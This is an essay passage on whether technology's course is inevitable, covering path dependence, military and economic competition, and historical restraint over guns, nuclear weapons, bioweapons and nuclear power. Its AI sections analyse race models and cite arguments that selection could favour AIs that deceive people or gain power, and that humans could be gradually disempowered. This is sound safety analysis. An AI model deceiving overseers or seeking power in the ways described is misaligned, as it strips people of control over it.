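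It comes from very few cases, however. The Spanish had not invented zero or gunpowder, which reached them from India and China, so the comparison is between the Americas and the whole of Eurasia. Historians count only three or four independent inventions of writing, and nearly every other literate society borrowed it. The Inca governed about ten million people with records made of knotted cords. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that separate civilisations developed. People in ancient Mexico did make small wheeled figures, but they built no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

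The differences also mattered a great deal. The Spanish had steel, guns, horses and ocean-going ships. They took the Aztec capital in 1521 with many thousands of local allies, after smallpox had swept through the city. The Aztecs might eventually have smelted iron, as a defender of convergence could argue, but that would have been too late for the people living in the capital in 1521. Similar tools also leave room for different institutions. Athenians and Spartans fought with the same kinds of spear and shield, but Athens governed itself by a mass assembly, while Sparta had two kings and a council of elders.

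### The completion conjecture

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture. As Sandberg quotes it in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

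The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices, so either an airship or a helicopter would satisfy it. It does not predict when a capability will appear or how widely people will use it.

Sandberg, a researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, qualifies the conjecture. People cannot build everything, because time and materials are finite. A machine with 20 parts, each chosen from 100 kinds, has 10^40 possible versions, most of which nobody will ever make. Sandberg therefore reads the conjecture as a claim about what an advanced civilisation could do if it, or some small group within it, wanted to. He grants that accidents and early choices shape which technologies people have for a while, and thinks this would contradict the conjecture only if the effect lasted in the long run.

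The order of arrival can still vary a lot. Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Some technologies are also delayed for a long time by lack of money. Charles Babbage designed a large mechanical calculator in the late 1840s, after the British government had stopped paying for an earlier one. The Science Museum in London finished building the later design in 1991, and Sandberg notes that nineteenth-century workshops could probably have made the parts.

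The conjecture is plausible, but it is almost impossible to refute while research continues. If a capability has not appeared, a defender can say that it will come later or was not important. The conjecture is therefore a poor guide to the next thirty years. Because some possible technologies could end civilisation, Sandberg sees it as a good reason for coordinated action to try to stop it from coming true, rather than a reason for resignation.

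### Who decides what works

Social constructivists mostly dispute the claim about form. Their best-known case is a 1984 study of the bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the 1870s, the fashionable bicycle had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, so one turn of the pedals on a wheel 1.5 metres across carried the rider 4.7 metres. Young men who raced loved it, but older riders and women in long skirts saw a machine that was hard to mount and could throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that the same machine can work for one group and fail for another.

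The "safety bicycle" of 1885 had two wheels of similar size and a chain that drove the back one. In 1888, John Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre, which reduced vibration. Racers didn't care about vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win. The groups didn't agree on what a good bicycle was until then.

The study shows that a design can be called efficient only for a particular purpose. It is weaker evidence that the bicycle's design could have ended up very different. With a chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a 75-centimetre wheel covers the same 4.7 metres per pedal turn, without the risk of a long fall. Air tyres were faster and more comfortable. Since everyone gained, the safety bicycle would probably have won under many different social arrangements. A later episode is stronger evidence that people's choices matter. In 1933,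 Francis Faure rode a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back, and broke the record for distance cycled in an hour. The sport's governing body then barred recumbents from its races, and they have remained rare.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a middle position he called technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires investors, trained staff, laws and customers with compatible equipment, and it becomes much harder to change. For example, American cities that spread out to suit the car cannot easily become dense enough for walking.

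Before the First World War, Greater London had about 65 electricity suppliers and ten frequencies of current, largely because British politicians favoured local control, while one company supplied most of Chicago. Dafoe cites Hughes's account of Britain as an example of a political preference that lasted until it became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament authorised a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the cost of the fragmented system. Even so, Londoners had lived with a different kind of electricity system for decades.

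### How chance can pick a winner

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how early accidents can permanently decide which of several competing technologies prevails. This lasting effect of early choices or accidents is called path dependence. Arthur's model relies on increasing returns to adoption, a term that covers both network effects and the falling costs of a learning curve.

Suppose technologies A and B compete. Half of all buyers value A 7 points more than B, and the other half value B 7 points more than A. Each user of a technology also adds 2 points to its value for later buyers. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and at first they all pick their favourite. Once A is four users ahead, its extra 8 points outweigh the 7 points by which some buyers prefer B, so everyone who arrives from then on picks A. The same happens with B if it gets four ahead first. If neither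 starts with a lead, one technology gets four users ahead after 16 buyers on average, and each is equally likely to win.

Suppose that 60 per cent of buyers prefer A. Without increasing returns, A would get about 60 per cent of the market. With them, all later buyers eventually choose the same technology, and the less popular B still wins about one time in six. If each earlier user adds only 1 point, a technology needs a lead of eight users before every later buyer chooses it, and B wins only about one time in 27. Chance therefore matters most when people care more about what others use than about the technologies themselves.

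The model assumes that buyers do not look ahead and that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned A could make A's lead almost certain by giving it away to the first few buyers.

### Keyboards and electric cars

Economists disagree about how often path dependence has locked out a better technology. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of this, arguing that it survived because typists had learned it and firms had bought it. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and a US Navy study in 1944 found that retraining typists to use it would quickly pay for itself. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to David in 1990 that the Navy's study was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a government test in 1956, retrained Dvorak typists did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice.

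Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence that the world lost little by adopting QWERTY, but they did not show that QWERTY had to win. French typists use another layout, AZERTY, and manage well. When the choices are nearly equal, chance can determine which one wins, and users lose little as a result.

The alternatives differed more in the case of cars. American makers built 1,575 electric cars in 1900 and only 936 petrol ones. Dafoe thinks many claims of path dependence are overstated, including the claim that electric cars could have won with more investment, because some technologies were more viable. Physics largely supports him. A kilogram of petrol could deliver dozens of times as much useful work as a kilogram of lead-acid battery, even though the engine wasted most of the fuel's energy. But many early trips were short, and in 2021 the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana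 Nielsen estimated that most American makers might have chosen electric cars if the power grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier.

Electric cars returned once lithium batteries became cheap, and by 2024 they made up almost nine in ten new cars sold in Norway, where the government had favoured them for decades. The petrol car's dominance lasted most of a century but was not permanent, as Sandberg's long-run reading would predict. It also affected people who had no part in the choice, because buyers could compare range and price without considering the exhaust fumes that others breathed.

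### What each scale can show

Close-up studies of technology tend to find that people's choices matter, while long-run studies tend to find broad patterns. Dafoe compares the two to rival ways of studying water. Some scientists show that wind makes ripples or that thrown stones make waves. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain how the Moon could pull on it. The first group would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because nobody has found the mechanism.

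Researchers who study a single decision closely can establish who made it, what they turned down and who benefited, but not whether the rejected design would have come back twenty years later. Researchers who study longer periods can detect such a return, but they treat a fifty-year delay as a small error and pay little attention to the form an invention takes. They also have only one human history to study. Kelly (2010), a technology writer, argues that inventions would arrive in a very similar sequence if history were rerun, but nobody can run that experiment.

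Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Dafoe cites it as a trend so regular that people could predict chips years ahead, but keeping it regular took a great deal of organising. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers met to write a shared roadmap of what their suppliers and laboratories had to achieve by which year, and they kept hiring researchers to meet it. In 1995, people could predict fairly well from the trend how dense chips would be in 2005, but not which companies would make them. The trend would have failed if the industry had stopped paying for the research.

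## Does competition force states and firms to adopt new technology?

Chipmakers kept paying for that research partly because each had rivals ready to take its customers. Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism is a general account of this kind of pressure. It holds that military and economic competition selects the technologies that societies end up with, and that this explains long-run trends in technology.

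### How selection works

Suppose several neighbouring kingdoms fight with bows, and one king gives his soldiers muskets. He wins battles and takes land, and the taxes from that land pay for more muskets. The other kings can copy him, find an ally who has muskets, or lose territory. A century later there are muskets everywhere in the region, either because rulers bought them or because those who refused lost their kingdoms. This can happen even though every king might have preferred that they all keep using bows. Firms face a milder version of the same pressure. For example, a shipping line that refuses to carry containers loses customers.

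Competition forces states and firms to adopt a technology only if it gives its users a real advantage, the users can use that advantage against others, and the others cannot protect themselves from it. Violins, for example, give a kingdom no power over its neighbours, so the neighbours can ignore them.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes selection as a set of nested circles, with psychology and local decisions at the centre, then culture, then military and economic competition, and the natural environment outermost. A few people can invent a new style of art, but they need money to spread it widely, so they must compete for resources. A society can be rich and still lose a war, or win all its wars and still exhaust its soil. Selection in the outer circles is rare but overrides selection in the inner ones. Wars, for example, are rare in any given year but common over centuries.

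Dafoe's wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, is also compatible with social constructivism. Cyclists selected among early bicycles too, but they chose by their own tastes and faced no military competition that would penalize a poor choice.

Most governments and firms act before a competitor beats them. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes, which Dafoe calls "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Generals do something similar when they run war games and buy a weapon because they foresee losing without it. Competition can therefore affect what a country builds even during decades of peace.

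Competitive pressure can come from a mistaken belief about a rival. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own partly to close this "missile gap". By the end of 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a small number and that the United States was ahead. Better information could have corrected the mistake sooner.

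### Japan and the gun

To test his theory, Dafoe looked for a community that had turned away from a technology useful in war. He chose Japan.

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Regional lords were fighting a long civil war, and within two years Japanese smiths were making copies. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30 per cent of Japanese forces. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* argues that centuries of warfare in all three places selected for states with similar institutions, much as snow selects for white hares. These are strong examples of the mechanism Dafoe describes.

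Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns until 1868. In 1607, the government authorised only one town, Nagahama, to make guns. It later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made any, so that they would not look for unauthorised customers. Lords had to spend long periods in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. The expense left them less to spend on armies. The government expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and allowed only a few foreigners to trade.

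The Tokugawa had thus removed most of the competition that made guns necessary. No lord could easily arm against his neighbours, and no foreign fleet threatened the coast. Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that Japan could do this only because it was an island, and that the fear of invasion would have been much stronger on the steppes of Asia.

Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) presents a theory in which prosperity helps determine whether deadlier weapons bring peace or violence. Deadly weapons deter attacks, but they also shorten lives, which makes investing in a farm or a trade less worthwhile. Where such investments pay well, deterrence outweighs this effect and peace encourages more investment, as in Tokugawa Japan. Deadlier weapons make violence worse where the returns are poor. On this account, a government that wants to contain a weapon needs to restrict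 it and also ensure that people have a good living to protect.

Dafoe exaggerates in saying that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms. The writer Noel Perrin popularised a similar story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), but later historians have estimated that between 150,000 and 200,000 guns stayed in circulation. Farmers borrowed licensed guns to scare boars and deer away from their crops, and samurai practised marksmanship as a martial art. In Sakai, another gunmaking town, output rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, long after the controls began, then fell to 500 or fewer by about 1700.

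The Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped improving them. When a Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock in 1721, European armies had largely replaced their matchlocks, but in Japan flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. The Tokugawa therefore contained guns more than they abandoned them. For more than two centuries, they limited who could make guns, who could hold them and what for.

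Japan's isolation ended soon after July 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with orders to open the country to American trade. Some of his ships were steamers that could move against the wind. By Dafoe's account, Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he answered, "I'll bring more." He returned with more ships in 1854 and got a treaty.

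Some Japanese had foreseen this. In 1825, the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan reported that the coastal defences at Edo were poor. But the shogunate was weak by then, and could rearm the country only by letting the lords rearm too. When it finally did, two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, helped overthrow it in 1868.

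The new government ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. It sent students and officials abroad to learn Western industry and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

This is good evidence that a society cannot practise restraint forever when others around it do not, but weaker evidence that giving up guns was the mistake. Japan in 1853 lacked steam engines, modern iron foundries and heavy naval guns, and it would have lacked them even if its smiths had made matchlocks at full speed since 1600. China never gave up guns, yet it lost a war to Britain in 1842. Its government then faced foreign armies for half a century but modernised only in part, which is why it lost to Japan. Governments that fail to adopt new technology lose out to competitors, but this pressure does not guarantee that they will adopt it.

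### What two centuries of data suggest

Measuring how strongly competition usually pushes countries to adopt new technology requires evidence from more than one country. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested this effect on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

One argument is that most countries adopt technology from abroad, and that industries with something to lose lobby their governments to block it. A government gives in when it feels safe, but overrides the lobby when it fears that falling behind will expose it to attack or coercion. This fear is more common when power is spread evenly among states, because more states then have plausible challengers.

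Milner and Solstad scored how concentrated power was among states each year, from 0 if all states were equal to 1 if a single state had everything. They calculated the score from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. They compared it with yearly growth in each country's use of each technology per person, allowing for wars, democracy and how much neighbouring countries used the technology.

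Milner and Solstad found that the use of new technology grew faster when power was less concentrated among states. Use grew by an average of 4.26 per cent a year, but when the measure of concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, growth rose to 5.6 per cent, enough to double use in about 12 years instead of 16. This effect was larger than that of wars, civil wars or a change of political regime. It was about a fifth larger still when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against an enemy. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

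The study's more than 80,000 observations make the result look more certain than it is. The concentration score has only one value a year, so there are in effect 188 data points, and consecutive years are much alike. When Milner and Solstad analysed the data year by year and allowed for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained clear. The score also includes steel and energy, which are themselves signs of technology, but the result held without them.

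By the same estimate, use would still grow by about 2.9 per cent a year when competition was weaker, with power one standard deviation more concentrated than average. Rivalry between states makes adoption faster, but people also adopt technologies because they are useful or profitable.

Milner and Solstad use Sweden's railways to show how a government changes its mind. Parliament had debated and rejected state funding for more than a quarter of a century. Some opponents had warned that trains might spread cholera, and private investors had tried and failed to build lines. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out, more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in a speech to parliament, which soon voted for large public investment. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The Swedes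 had known for years that trains could move troops, so it was the new fear of war that changed parliament's decision. Nobody had attacked Sweden, which makes this a clear case of vicarious selection.

### A race to build the first AI

Competition affects how people develop a technology as well as whether they adopt it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

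Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

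Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the loss are equal:

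*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it seldom faces the risks of its own AI and has less reason to be careful.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1. When μ is 2, capability matters twice as much relative to cutting corners.

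| What each team knows | Disaster, 2 teams, μ = 1 | Disaster, 5 teams, μ = 1 | Disaster, 2 teams, μ = 2 | Disaster, 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks with safety. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

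Adding teams can reduce the danger. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions slow teams down and that there is a single winner. The result about the number of teams has some support from a different model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In that model, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The result about information is more fragile because it depends on teams choosing their safety level once and never responding to one another.

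### When holding back pays

A two-player game is enough to show when competition forces a race. Each player can hold back or race, and the table gives one player's payoff.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If two players each score one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does, both will race. They then get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that countries face this dilemma, which it identifies as a central assumption of those who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

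Now suppose that racing endangers both players, so that racing alone is worth only 2. A player who expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, which is worth 3. If *p* is the probability that the other holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But the same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is.

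*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that a catastrophe that would hurt everyone cancels out of each side's calculation, so the fear of being overtaken still drives the race. In the game, the danger cancels out only if the other player races. Suppose the danger lowers both players' original payoffs by *d* whenever either of them races. If the other player races, the danger is there either way, so racing is still better by one point. But if the other player holds back, racing creates the danger, so restraint is better whenever *d* is above 1.

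Taken together, the two cases mean that restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*d*. With a danger of 2, a player needs to think the other is more likely than not to hold back. With a danger of 4, any chance above one in four is enough. Greater danger reduces the trust that restraint requires, but some trust is always needed, because a player who is certain that the other will race should race too.

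Officials may also misjudge either number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Real rivals can also watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the firms pace themselves to stay in line with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and greater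 patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

If the two firms start level with safety research, they do better when both pace than when both race, provided the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from racing. For example, if racing would add 5 percentage points to the yearly growth of both firms' profits, the risk has to exceed about 5 per cent a year. This threshold is very high because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

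Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a long lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made their race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to a rival's move. AI companies release new models several times a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit them better. The companies also keep some of their best models private for a time, and this kind of secrecy makes pacing hard to sustain.

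### What people give up to keep up

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known general argument about such traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning 1,000 dollars a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm a dollar a month, so together they lose all their profits. A filter solves the problem for 300 dollars a month, and once every farm has one, each earns 700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns 999 dollars and everyone else earns 699. The others do the same, one after another, until no farm makes any money.

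Alexander argues that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, some will do it, and the rest must follow or disappear. He lists four things that hold this back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers or voters, and coordination. He thinks technology will weaken the physical limits, since machines do not need rest as workers do. He takes Nick Land's picture of runaway competition seriously but, unlike Land, wants to stop the process.

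In the lake example, an authority could solve the problem by fining owners 400 dollars for running without a filter, which would make it cheaper to leave the filter on. Real lakes often have such an authority. The trap is hardest to escape when nobody has authority over all the competitors, as is usually the case between states.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well. Hendrycks fears that firms and armies under pressure will favour systems that act with little supervision, and that some of these will be good at deceiving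 people or gaining power. But developers choose which traits to copy, as dog breeders do, and they can select against deception if they can detect it, so the danger is greatest where deceptive behaviour looks the same as good behaviour.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower process in which competition to replace people with AI could erode their influence, even if no AI seizes power or deceives anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, each firm and agency has a reason to replace people, and each replacement removes some of people's leverage. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. It may also fear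 that rivals will overtake it if it keeps people in jobs that machines do better.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues' essay on the inevitability of automation, raises a similar worry by comparing AI with natural resources. It points out that rulers of countries that depend on oil or minerals tend to care more about controlling the resource than about treating people well.

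Norway is an important exception. It was already a well-established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, so voters could decide who would get the money. It has remained a democracy, with a generous welfare state. Kulveit et al. are right that economic dependence protects people, but other things do too. Norway's case suggests that citizens have the best chance of keeping control if they write the rules before they lose their economic leverage.

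### How strong the pressure is

Adaptationist theories are easy to fit to events afterwards. Their supporters can say that a country that adopted a technology under threat was responding to competition, that one that adopted it without a threat foresaw one, and that one that did not adopt it has yet to come under pressure. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to human societies at some level of abstraction, but he denies that social scientists therefore need to change their methods much. Dafoe's theory is most useful when it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as Milner and Solstad's prediction that adoption would slow when power was concentrated.

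Selection between states has also weakened. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but conquest has been rare since 1945. A state that falls behind today will usually be poorer and less influential, but it will survive. Wiblin argued to Dafoe that fear of a French invasion has little influence on housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, but replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still move governments to act. That is true, but governments can also question whether those warnings are accurate.

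*Water Above the Ocean* cites the Amish as an example of people who resist the incentives of the modern world. There are about 400,000 of them in North America, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years, although their communities refuse cars and mains electricity. But they live inside the United States, whose armed forces protect them without asking them to adopt anything. A community can practise restraint for a very long time if someone else competes on its behalf, but the state that protects it does not have that option.

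Firms also have more slack than the theory suggests. The economist Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. In an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in Indian textile mills, consultants introduced standard practices such as tracking stock and recording defects, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Factories elsewhere had used these practices for decades. The mills had survived without them, partly because tariffs kept out foreign rivals and owners rarely trusted outsiders to manage a new plant.

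Frontier AI companies are much less protected from competition, since many customers can switch to a rival's model within a day. Yet OpenAI partially paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and was still among the leaders that autumn, so a leading company can evidently pause for that long without losing its position. No leading company has tried a six-month pause, and it is unknown how much longer than two weeks one could safely last.

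## When have societies held a technology back, and when have they failed?

AI companies have so far paused for weeks at most, but governments, scientists and voters have held other technologies back for decades. In other cases, they tried hard and failed.

### Where the cases come from

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled the longest list of cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, he reserves the word "restraint" for decisions meant to last indefinitely, but his survey also includes long delays, whatever their cause. Alongside the Tokugawa controls on firearms, it lists mechanised sawmills, which English investors ignored for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and OGAS, an early Soviet plan for a national computer network, which a government committee stopped. In an online comment, Maas said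 there were about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis.

The research group AI Impacts has a stricter rule: its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harm that would not have fallen directly on them. A manufacturer that drops a product because it loses money does not count. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have been worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars during the covid-19 pandemic, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several after ordinary trials.

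Neither list can show how often restraint works, because both came from searches for successes. Estimating that would require examining failed attempts as well.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

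Countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did so for different reasons. Sweden began its research in 1945 and could probably have built a bomb by about 1970. But its armed forces came to see that a bomb would take money from the aircraft and ships they needed more, and the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Korea started a programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. The United States threatened to end its support, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart around 1990, as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola.

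Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than the law. He notes that the basic secrets got out, but a bomb still requires rare materials and specialised components, which governments could restrict. The system did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. All five states that had tested a bomb before 1968 still have nuclear weapons, so the treaty has limited their spread but has not eliminated them.

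### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

By the mid-1990s, several armies had worked on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against these weapons. On 13 October 1995, governments agreed on a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people, and it came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used in battle.

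The protocol banning blinding lasers has wide support, and Sandberg sees little interest in such weapons. Armies also gave up little by accepting it, since they could still use their guns. They have partly got round the ban by developing lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable cameras.

Biological weapons had a longer history and were harder to give up. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors.

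The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until President Boris Yeltsin did so in 1992. By then one senior scientist had described the programme to British intelligence, and another soon described it to American intelligence.

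Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Having a substitute therefore makes it easier for a country to give up a weapon, but doesn't guarantee that it will. No country now admits to having biological weapons, and Sandberg thinks that the taboo against them and general political agreement are limiting their spread. He also expects the risk to grow, because the treaty banning them still has no means of enforcement.

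### Nuclear power

Some countries have turned away from nuclear power while their neighbours adopted it, so the decision was clearly political. Jeffrey Heninger compares four countries in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies from AI Impacts. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, under a plan the government announced without parliamentary debate after the 1973 oil crisis.

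In the United States, local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the safety regulator kept tightening its rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only two of the power reactors that American utilities began after 1978 had entered service by 2024, both at Vogtle in Georgia.

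Heninger estimates what the United States loses by holding back nuclear power. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If better rules made nuclear power 20 dollars per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, switching a fifth of the supply from coal to nuclear would save 16 billion dollars and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. The price difference is an optimistic guess, and American coal use has fallen a lot since 2010, but even a fraction of those deaths would be a serious loss.

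Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and shut the last ones in April 2023. Heninger cites a study of the first half of the closures, which estimated that they led to 3.4 billion dollars a year in extra running costs and climate damage, and 1,100 additional deaths a year. The study estimated the benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at 0.2 billion dollars.

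Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In a second referendum in 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. But on 23 September 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law doesn't authorise any reactors, and construction is still years away. A poll in June found that about 55 per cent of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Italy has operated no nuclear plants for 36 years, though it has imported a lot of nuclear electricity from neighbouring countries, and the halt may still prove temporary.

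Restrictions on building reactors also slowed the technology itself. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts explains in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) that until about 1970, reactors followed a normal learning curve and became cheaper to build. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer small experiments, so they had less chance to learn how to build cheaply. High costs then gave utilities another reason not to build. Solar panels became cheap through the reverse of this feedback loop, as more building lowered costs and lower costs led to more building.

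### Cloning and editing embryos

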